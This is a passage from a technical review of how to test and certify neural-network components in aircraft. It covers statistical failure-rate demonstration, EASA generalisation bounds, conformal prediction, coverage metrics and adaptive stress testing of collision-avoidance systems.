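| 10⁻⁷ (DAL B target) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (DAL A target) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of failure-free trials needed from about 3/p₀ to 4.6/p₀. If the test plan allows one failure, engineers need about 4.7/p₀ trials for 95% confidence, and if it allows two, they need about 6.3/p₀. Allowing for failures matters with learned components because they seldom get through a large test without an error.

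### Why nobody can test to 10⁻⁹

Even a fleet of a thousand aircraft would take about a thousand years to accumulate three billion hours. Two papers from 1993 both concluded that nothing then available could shorten that time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

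They then tried to reach the target by extrapolating with reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how quickly it improves as testers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough, but a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs every second.

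Butler and Finelli argue that redundancy does not shorten testing. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million executions, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli object that this independence is an assumption that has to be tested, and that a test for such rare joint failures takes as long as a test of the whole system. They also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Networks trained on the same pictures can be expected to share errors too.

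Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which treats the unknown failure rate as a quantity with a probability distribution. An observer who starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the probability of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of failure-free operation therefore justify only a 50% chance of another thousand, and justifying a 50% chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours requires 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure. A development method's good record adds little evidence. Even if ten earlier projects that used the method all met their target, the same kind of calculation gives a one in twelve chance that the next will miss it.

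Neither paper treats the target as absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. They said the limit depends on the system and on the testing its developers can afford. They objected to people who used the 1993 argument to defend certification without any number.

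Their objection does not rule out less demanding claims. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. A target of 10⁻³ per approach needs 3,000 approaches, which a determined applicant could collect. For a DAL A function, black-box testing alone is infeasible, and no later work has changed that.

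### Using evidence from before the test

Before testing begins, an assessor usually has some evidence of a component's likely quality from code reviews, proofs and experience with similar systems. A Bayesian analysis can combine this evidence with the test results. Critics worry that assessors will choose whatever starting beliefs give the answer they want. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this worry. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds the least favourable probability distribution that fits them.

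For example, suppose earlier evidence justifies a 90% probability that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, and the assessor wants a 95% probability that it is at most 10⁻³. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the other 10% just above 10⁻³. After n tests without failure, the probability that the component meets the target is

0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

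which reaches 95% at n = 830. The earlier evidence has replaced more than two thirds of the 3,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach from limits on the failure rate to the worst-case probability that the software will run without failure in future.

However, the saving is only a constant factor. If both rates in the example are a million times smaller, the assessor still needs 830 million failure-free trials. With a feasible test, nearly all the final confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ has to come from the assessor's starting beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown this for a target of a million hours and a test of a thousand hours.

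Some starting beliefs also can't be justified for learned components. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini recommended treating good development practice as evidence that a program might contain no faults, and so might never fail, however long it runs. Nobody can believe this of a runway detector whose developers have counted its errors. The belief can still be justified for a small network with a proof over its whole ODD, but only for failures that the proved property rules out.

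### Generalisation bounds and EASA's objective LM-04

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for applicants, and objective LM-04 asks them to "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The bound limits the generalisation gap G, the difference between a model's error in operation and its error on the data that developers used. It has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The probability concerns the data: if developers repeated the procedure with many random data sets of the same size, the gap would stay below ε in at least a share 1 − δ of them.

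The classic way to get such a bound uses only the training data. This is difficult because training picks the function that fits the examples best, so a low training error may be luck. The bound therefore has to hold for every function the training could have chosen. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured the size of this choice by what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which a family of models can assign two labels in every possible combination. For a VC dimension d and N training examples, EASA gives the bound

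G < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

With d = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(2N/d) = ln 200 ≈ 5.30, so the first term is about 52,983 and the second is ln 20 ≈ 3. Their sum divided by N is 0.053, and the square root is 0.23. A detector with a training error of 1% could therefore have an error of 24% in operation, and a bound that loose is useless for a safety assessment. To bring the gap down to 0.01, developers would need about 1.2 billion examples. Even a dimension of 10,000 is modest, since the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and the small ACAS Xu networks already have 13,000 parameters.

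EASA recognises the problem. It writes that for large models these bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it leaves applicants free to use sharper ones if researchers find them. Meanwhile it points to bounds from the testing phase. If developers freeze the network first and then draw n fresh test cases, the function no longer depends on the data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it alone:

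P(|true error − test error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 100,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is √(ln 40 / 200,000), or about 0.004. The formula does not depend on the number of weights. The resulting limit is about fifty times tighter than the VC bound and uses a tenth as much data, but it requires a large set of labelled cases that the developers must not use for training. A separate objective, LM-14, requires applicants to check the bounds they promised against the test set.

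When errors are rare, the observed error rate varies little from sample to sample. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this fact, so its bound is looser than necessary. If the network makes no errors in the 100,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.004 on the error rate, whereas the zero-failure rule gives 0.00003. For small target error rates, applicants should use the exact binomial calculation, from which the zero-failure rule is derived.

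### Conformal prediction

An error rate describes the network as a whole. Conformal prediction attaches a margin to each output instead, and it works for any model. For the bearing-life estimator, engineers would proceed as follows:

1. Set aside n bearings with known lives that played no part in training.
2. Record how far the network's estimate is from the true life of each.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α, and sort the errors. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
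4. Report each new estimate as a range, the estimate plus or minus q.

With 999 bearings and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 40 hours, an estimate of 600 hours becomes a range of 560 to 640 hours. The new bearing's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it falls within the first 950 at least 95% of the time. The argument requires only that the new bearing be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities.

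This coverage is an average over bearings. Suppose one bearing in ten runs hot, and the range contains the true life of every cool bearing but only half of the hot ones. Overall coverage is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, which meets the guarantee even though coverage for hot bearings is only 50%. Engineers can get 95% coverage for each group by calibrating hot and cool bearings separately, but no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

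The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 bearings, the true coverage for a particular set is usually within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. To permit only one miss in 100,000, engineers need at least 99,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the method returns an infinite range.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a stability guarantee for one input, much as a verifier does, but by sampling. Engineers start with an ordinary classifier and build a second one from it. The second classifier adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the first classifier on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the first classifier gives the winning answer with probability at least p > ½, the second classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

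R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so engineers estimate it. If 1,000 noisy copies all give "runway", then by the zero-failure rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. For σ = 0.25, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, the radius R is then 0.69. An input image for the VGG-16 classifier has 150,528 values, so a change of 0.69 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. Increasing the sample to 100,000 unanimous copies raises R only to about 1.0.

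The guarantee applies to the noise-averaged classifier, not the original network, so an applicant who relies on it must use the averaged version in flight. At ten pictures a second and 1,000 copies of each, the aircraft's computer would have to run the network 10,000 times a second. At this confidence level, the certificate can be wrong in up to 5% of cases. It also covers only stability, so an averaged classifier that consistently misses a runway can still have a large radius.

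### A proposed certificate for very low failure rates

Levy and Perl propose a certificate, based on statistical testing, that regulators could require. An authority first publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances that the test must cover. The developer then uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

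RoMA takes one image that the network classifies correctly and generates many slightly altered copies. It runs the network on each copy and records the highest score that any wrong class receives. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they don't, tries to transform them so that they do. It uses the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong class scores above a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for randomly drawn images of one category, such as "pedestrian detected", averages the results, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

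RoMA can estimate probabilities far smaller than one over the number of samples because it fits a normal curve to them. For the small ACAS Xu networks, Levy and Perl report that its estimates were within 1% of exact values and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact calculation. But agreement to within 1% is poor support for claims about probabilities of 10⁻⁹. On a normal curve, that probability lies six standard deviations from the mean. A thousand samples seldom reach beyond three or four, so a normality test on them checks the middle of the curve rather than the far end, where the claim applies. Levy and Perl also warn that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic region of failures.

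A second difficulty is the number of samples the Hoeffding margin requires. The paper says developers can calculate in advance how many they need for a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but it does not give the number. For scores between 0 and 1, it is ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

The case study, an emergency braking system for cars, divides the permitted failure probability among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, and weights each by how often it occurs. It describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. It also compares a probability per disturbed picture with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, although a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. The tools start from correctly classified pictures, so the calculation leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even without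 a disturbance. Separating the public decision about risk from the technical test is a useful idea, but the proposed test measures stability near pictures that the network already handles well.

### From a system target to an error rate per picture

Pai avoids the need for tiny error rates by deriving the learned component's allowed error rate from the aircraft function it supports. The example system warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A malfunction of this warning counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. After dividing this target among the parts of the system, Pai allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations.

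The camera delivers 12 pictures in the time available for a warning, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. It fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. When each picture is an independent trial with miss probability p, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. This reaches the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per picture, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. Half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124 serves as the tolerance in Hoeffding's inequality. With a tolerance of 0.012 and a permitted error probability of 0.001, the test needs 26,393 independent pictures.

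A development team can reach these numbers. Missing the sign in one picture out of ten is ordinary for a detector, and it is enough to meet the safety target. The calculation covers missed signs but not false alarms, which are left to later work. Its weak point is the assumption that the pictures are independent, because 12 pictures taken within seconds of one another show the same sign in the same light.

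### Are the test cases independent?

If glare hides the sign in one picture, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 pictures or none. It could then meet the required miss rate of 0.1 per picture and still miss the sign in one taxi operation out of ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent, but says the formula only sets requirements, which engineers must then verify with realistic, correlated data. This resolves the problem only if they verify the requirement for whole taxi operations, because the example above meets the requirement for single pictures. By the zero-failure rule, this verification requires about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a missed sign.

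When failures are correlated, a test may need to be much longer. Suppose a detector fails on one frame in 1,000 overall, and each failure has a 99% chance of being followed by another, so failures come in runs of about 100 frames. If frames were independent, the detector would have a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 frames without a failure, which is less than two minutes of video at 30 frames a second. With the runs, that chance rises to 97%, and engineers would need about 300,000 frames to reduce it to 5%.

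Salako and Zhao used this model, which the statistician Klotz introduced, to study an assessor who is unsure whether tests are independent. The target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, taken from the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessor assigned a 5% probability to the outcomes being positively correlated. In the least favourable case, the probability that the system met the target rose at first as failure-free tests accumulated, then fell towards zero. It fell because a very long run of successes is more likely if the tests all give the same result than if they are independent and the system is good but imperfect.

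More testing of the same kind can't remove this doubt, so the assessor needs other evidence that the tests differ from one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a few failures can help. The paper deals with conventional software, but the point suits learned components well because they do fail in tests, and engineers can see whether the failures cluster.

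The usual remedy is to count a whole approach or taxi operation as one trial. This shrinks the sample from millions of frames to thousands of flights, and flights at the same airport may still resemble each other. EASA asks for a test set that has no data point in common with the training data. Two neighbouring frames are different data points, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set would satisfy that rule. Engineers should therefore divide the data by flight or by airport.

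A test set loses value as developers reuse it and learn from the results. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each have a failure rate of one in 1,000 and fail on different cases. Each has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers can correct for this if they choose the candidates before testing. For 100 candidates and 100,000 cases, the Hoeffding margin grows only from 0.0043 to 0.0064. There is no similarly simple correction if they study the failures and use them to design the next version. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, allows developers to evaluate several models on the same test set but warns that they must control this carefully to preserve the guarantees. EASA notes that returning to an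 earlier development step may require a new test set.

### Do the test cases represent operation?

A measured error rate applies only to the mix of conditions in the test data. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of runways in clear air and 5% in fog. If fog makes up 1% of the test pictures, the measured rate is about 0.15%. An operator who flies in fog 20% of the time will see a rate of 1.08%, about seven times as high, even though the detector's miss rate in each condition is the same. Adding test pictures from the original mix would make the 0.15% estimate more precise but no closer to the operator's rate.

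EASA expects applicants to check whether their data follow the right distribution. They can use standard statistical tests for quantities such as altitude, time of day or brightness. EASA concedes that nobody can list every possible background for whole images, and it suggests either methods that reduce images to fewer dimensions or a function that tests whether a data set comes from the expected distribution. Supporters of statistical evidence add that engineers can measure the error rate separately for each condition and recombine the rates for each operator, as long as they know how often each condition occurs. Engineers can also check during flight that inputs still resemble the test data, which Cima and colleagues call an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data.

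Simulation can supply far more cases, and statistical model checking applies the same counting methods to simulated runs of a whole system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have eased the shortage of test hours since 1993, but that doubts about the test equipment and about how answers are judged right or wrong then become the main limit. For a camera system, those doubts concern the rendered pictures and the labels. If people mislabel one picture in 1,000, a test can't establish an error rate of one in 10,000 until someone has checked the disputed cases.

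Random sampling also finds few examples of rare conditions. If low sun on a wet runway occurs on one approach in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 approaches has about a three in four chance of containing no such case. Engineers can collect extra examples of a rare condition and reduce their weight in the estimate, a technique called importance sampling, but they first have to know which conditions to look for.

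## The case for testing by coverage and by search

Randomly chosen test flights seldom include rare conditions such as low sun on a wet runway, so some engineers pick their test cases deliberately. They either spread the tests over every kind of situation the component could encounter, which is testing by coverage, or use an optimisation program to search for inputs that make the component fail, which is testing by search.

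Supporters argue that testing needs fewer modelling assumptions than proof. A verifier analyses a mathematical description of the network, whereas a test can run the actual software, including its image processing, rounding and timing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of a collision-avoidance system, which the FAA had supplied as compiled programs, without access to their internal state. They note that exhaustive methods often have to simplify such a system or check only part of it. Like a verifier's counterexample, a failed test also gives engineers a concrete case they can replay to look for the cause and judge whether it could happen in service.

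### One test can cover all the code

Under DO-178C, the structural coverage required of tests depends on the DAL. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL A, they must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which shows that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an altitude alerter sounds if the deviation exceeds 300 feet and the pilot has switched the alert on. MC/DC takes three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test or to a function that isn't in the requirements.

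The program that runs a ReLU network makes almost no decisions except whether each unit's sum is negative. A single picture normally produces both positive and negative sums, so it executes every statement and takes both branches. Because the decision has only one condition, the same picture also achieves MC/DC. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write that one test case can reach 100% coverage.

### Neuron coverage

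Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed counting units instead of lines of code in *DeepXplore* (2017). Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (units with output above t on at least one test) / (all units)

In the small network h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the input (1, 0) activates only h₁ and the input (0, 1) activates only h₂, so these two tests cover both hidden units at an activation threshold of t = 0. Larger networks seemed to need more tests. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, so testers apparently still had units left to cover. The DeepXplore tool altered pictures to raise coverage and kept those on which several similarly trained networks disagreed.

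DeepGauge (Ma et al., 2018) refined the measure by dividing the range of outputs that each unit produced during training into k sections and counting the sections that the tests reached. It also counted outputs outside that range. Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by looking for pairs of tests between which one unit changes sign, the other units in its layer do not, and a unit in the next layer changes sign as a result.

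*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies these measures to a small network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from runway pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. The 7,386 test pictures activated 68% of the network's units at t = 0. They reached 62% of the sections with k = 10, but 44% with k = 1,000, and met 28% of the sign-change conditions. The same tests can therefore look fairly thorough or poor, depending on the measure. It is also unclear what to do about a unit that never activates because, as Usman and colleagues observe, the tests may have missed something, or the network may not need that unit.

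### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

The early work assumed that tests with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* with 2,095 test suites for eight networks. They used attack algorithms, which search for small changes that make a network misclassify a picture, and modified them to raise neuron coverage too. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with successful attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural.

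Attacks are a poor model of what a camera captures in flight, so results on ordinary pictures matter more. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes an experiment that grouped misclassified pictures by similarity and counted each group as one fault. Retraining on most of a group corrected about two thirds of the remaining pictures in it, but under a third of those in other groups, which supports the grouping. The researchers then drew 60 random test sets of each size and compared their coverage with the number of faults they found. Across 20 combinations of four networks and five sizes, the rank correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29 and was statistically significant in two. Geometric diversity, which measures how varied the pictures themselves are, correlated better with faults, at 0.25 to 0.39. These correlations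 are still weak, but the measure does not require access to the tested network's internals.

The version of MC/DC for networks did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), where its correlation with the share of attack pictures was −0.54 across 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 between neuron coverage and a standard robustness score. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers one explanation for the earlier successes, which is that they came from the search for attacks and not from the coverage that accompanied it.

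Some results are more favourable. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes studies in which surprise coverage, which compares the activations that a test produces with those from the training data, did correlate with errors. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) also finds useful correlations for some measures, but concludes that they are not robust. Usman and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a hidden flaw that made it answer "7" when a picture contained a small white square. When they added pictures with the square to the tests, coverage of sections and of out-of-range outputs rose, but plain neuron coverage and the MC/DC variants did not.

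Neural Coverage (NLC), a newer measure, uses the variance of the units' outputs and how they vary together, so it needs no thresholds. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a unit the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoided such drops by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Over 20 random orders of the same pictures, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from the score when to stop.

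Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage measure can be useful even if it correlates weakly with faults, because a few extreme cases may expose many faults while covering little. The measure could still show whether testing was complete. But *DeepXplore* and its successors measure coverage of what happens inside the trained network, and training may have left something out. A detector that never saw snow in training may have no units that respond to it, so a test set without snow could still activate every unit. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the same objection, that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. For certification, this seems a more serious problem than the weak correlation with faults, because a better coverage formula would not remove it.

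### Covering the operating conditions

Engineers can instead measure coverage of the ODD by listing the parameters that describe operation, dividing each into ranges, and counting the combinations that the tests include. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) recommends, among other evidence, coverage of requirements by the model's input space and data. The FAA similarly expects the data to cover the domain of valid input values, an expectation that Bezzecchi and colleagues call data completeness.

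For a runway detector, the list might look like this:

| Parameter | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 5 |
| Visibility | 4 |
| Direction of the sun | 4 |
| Height of the sun | 3 |
| Runway surface (dry, wet, snow) | 3 |
| Runway lights (on, off) | 2 |

These give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 combinations. Testers who can't run that many often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one test. There are 181 such pairs, and each test contains 15 of them. Covering them all takes at least 20 tests, because distance and visibility alone have 20 combinations. A good generator needs only a few more.

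Running fewer tests leaves some combinations of conditions untested. Glare from a wet runway depends on the sun's height, the sun's direction and the surface, which together have 36 combinations, so a set of 20 tests must miss at least 16 of them. Covering every combination of values for any three factors would take at least 80 tests.

ODD coverage also doesn't provide a failure rate. One successful approach in each of the 1,440 combinations is weak evidence about any of them. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out a miss rate of one in 1,000 in each combination separately would take 3,000 approaches per combination, or 4.3 million in all. Coverage includes only the parameters that someone thought to list, so if nobody listed scratches on the lens, a test set without them can still score 100%.

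Even so, this kind of coverage is easier to defend than neuron coverage. A reviewer can compare the list with the aircraft's intended operations and ask why something is missing, which isn't possible with a list of inactive units. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson argue similarly for tests that correspond to meaningful operating conditions. For a car, they consider robustness to weather changes more meaningful than robustness to image contrast changes.

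### Testing without a correct answer

Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is right, and labelling thousands of pictures is expensive. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether two outputs are related as expected. For example, if engineers mirror a picture from left to right, a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line should give the same distance on the opposite side.

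Suppose the network estimates that the aircraft is 2.0 metres left of the line in the original picture and 1.1 metres right of it in the mirrored one. The two distances should be equal but differ by 0.9 metres, so at least one is wrong by 0.45 metres or more. Engineers can detect this error without measuring the aircraft's true position, so they can repeat the check on every unlabelled picture they have.

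The method misses errors that satisfy the relation. For example, a network that always reports zero passes every mirror test. The relation must also be true, and the mirror relation is false if the camera sits to one side of the nose. Other relations hold only within limits. Light fog should not change the estimate much, but in dense fog the network should probably report that the line isn't visible. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which people and automatic checkers examined artificially generated test pictures. The generators often changed a picture so much that its original label no longer applied, and in such cases the test may report a failure when the network is correct.

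### Searching for failures

Falsification turns the hunt for a failure into an optimisation problem. Engineers give each simulated run a score for how comfortably it met the requirement. If a taxiing aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, the score could be

10 − (largest distance from the line during the run)

Each run's score is 10 minus the number of metres it strays, so runs that stray by 4, 7 and 9 metres score 6, 3 and 1. The search program changes the wind, the starting position or the light to lower the score, and a negative score means it has found a failure. For single pictures, attack algorithms can use the network's gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the output. Guo and colleagues report that such searches found more errors than coverage-guided ones.

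The worst failure a search can find may be very unlikely. For example, another aircraft could swerve at the last second and cause a collision that no avoidance system could prevent. Lee and colleagues therefore developed adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely path to a failure. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system then used on airliners. ACAS Xa is not a neural network, but the method would work the same way on one because it treats the system as a black box.

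The failure to find was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search worked as follows:

1. Draw a starting situation for two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic that researchers had fitted to radar data.
2. At each time step, choose a seed for the simulator's random number generator. The seed determines how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory.
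3. Add the logarithm of the probability of each step to the run's score, so that likely behaviour scores higher. At the end, add a reward if the aircraft had a near mid-air collision, or subtract their closest distance if they did not.
4. Use the scores to choose more promising seeds, and repeat up to 2,000 times.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that if the search chooses seeds, it does not have to control the sensor, aircraft and pilot models one by one.

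Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was below the other when it began climbing. They also searched 100 encounters with three aircraft and found 25 near mid-air collisions. In several, all three aircraft received the same instruction and closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness, which came from coordinating the aircraft in pairs, and were working on it.

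A second experiment ran each encounter with both systems and looked for cases in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. The same comparison would suit a retrained network, whose developers need to know whether it fails anywhere its predecessor succeeded.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

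The search found no near mid-air collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. The zero-failure rule can't settle this, because it applies only to independent tests drawn as they occur in operation, and a search chooses each test based on earlier ones.

For the same reason, the 18% is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues cite an FAA study in which a later version of ACAS Xa had a near mid-air collision in 0.017% of about six million simulated encounters. Failures were about a thousand times more common in the search because it was designed to find them.

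When a search finds no faults, engineers can better judge what that result is worth by measuring how well the same search finds faults they have planted. Kim and colleagues used 101 deliberately damaged versions of an image classifier, made with a tool that imitates developers' mistakes. The ordinary test set of 10,000 pictures exposed only 44 of them. If a search exposed nearly all of them, finding no faults in the undamaged network would be stronger evidence, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

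### Importance sampling

A search can also help to estimate how often failures happen, provided engineers use importance sampling to correct for the way they chose the tests. They draw inputs from a distribution q that produces many failures, and weight each failure by how much more or less likely the input is under the operational distribution p:

estimated failure probability = average over all samples of [p(x)/q(x) if x fails, otherwise 0]

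Suppose a component fails when a disturbance exceeds 4, and the disturbance follows a standard normal distribution. The failure probability is about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. With ordinary sampling, engineers need about 3.2 million samples to estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value. If they instead centre the sampling distribution at 4, about half the samples fail, and they weight each failure at x by e^(8 − 4x). A failure at 4.2, for example, counts as 0.00015 of a failure. They then need about 450 samples for the same precision.

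The estimate is accurate only if engineers know p. If the real disturbance has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the estimate, and drawing more samples would not reveal the mistake. For collision avoidance, p is easier to estimate because radar records show how aircraft fly. Nobody has a formula for the probability of a camera picture, so engineers have to apply the weights to parameters such as visibility and the height of the sun.

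The sampling distribution must also cover every important kind of failure. If the component also fails below −4, samples centred at 4 will almost never include those failures, so the estimate will settle at half the true value and still look precise.

### When the same test gives different results

A frozen runway detector that draws no random numbers gives the same answer for the same picture, apart from any rounding differences in the hardware, so one run is enough if the test allows a tolerance for rounding. But a simulated approach with random gusts, or a test of a model that draws random numbers itself, may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so passing once is not a meaningful result. For these tests, the requirement has to state a success rate, and the test plan has to fix the number of runs and permitted failures in advance.

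Suppose an approach must succeed in at least 95% of runs. Completing 59 runs without a failure demonstrates this with 95% confidence, but a good component that succeeds 99% of the time would pass this test only 55% of the time. Allowing up to four failures in 181 runs gives the same confidence, and the same component would pass about 96% of the time.

Engineers also have to count every run. In ordinary software development, people often repeat an erratic test until it passes. A scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so this habit would hide a serious fault. Recording the random seed lets engineers replay a failure exactly while they look for its cause, but they still need to test a fix that works for that seed on a fresh set of runs.

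### What the simulator leaves out

Searches depend on simulators because they need thousands of failures and near-failures, which would be too dangerous to produce in real flights. Lee and colleagues assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who comply perfectly with each advisory after a fixed delay, so their search could not find failures that begin with a noisy measurement or an ignored advisory. They also left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory. As a result, some of the sudden manoeuvres that the search found are even rarer in reality than the model predicts.

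Simulated tests of camera-based functions use rendered images, so a search for failures may find ones caused by a flaw in the simulator, such as the way it draws shadows. Engineers can expose these false alarms by recreating the scene with a real camera. Failures that the simulator can't produce are harder to deal with because simulated tests can't reveal them.

Engineers can partly check the simulator by rendering approaches that an aircraft has already flown and comparing the network's errors on the recorded and rendered images. If the network misses 2% of runways in the recordings but 0.5% in the rendered versions, the simulated failure rate is a quarter of the real one for those approaches. Engineers cannot make this comparison for dangerous situations that no aircraft has recorded, which are the situations where they most need the simulator.

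## The case for probabilistic verification of the whole control loop

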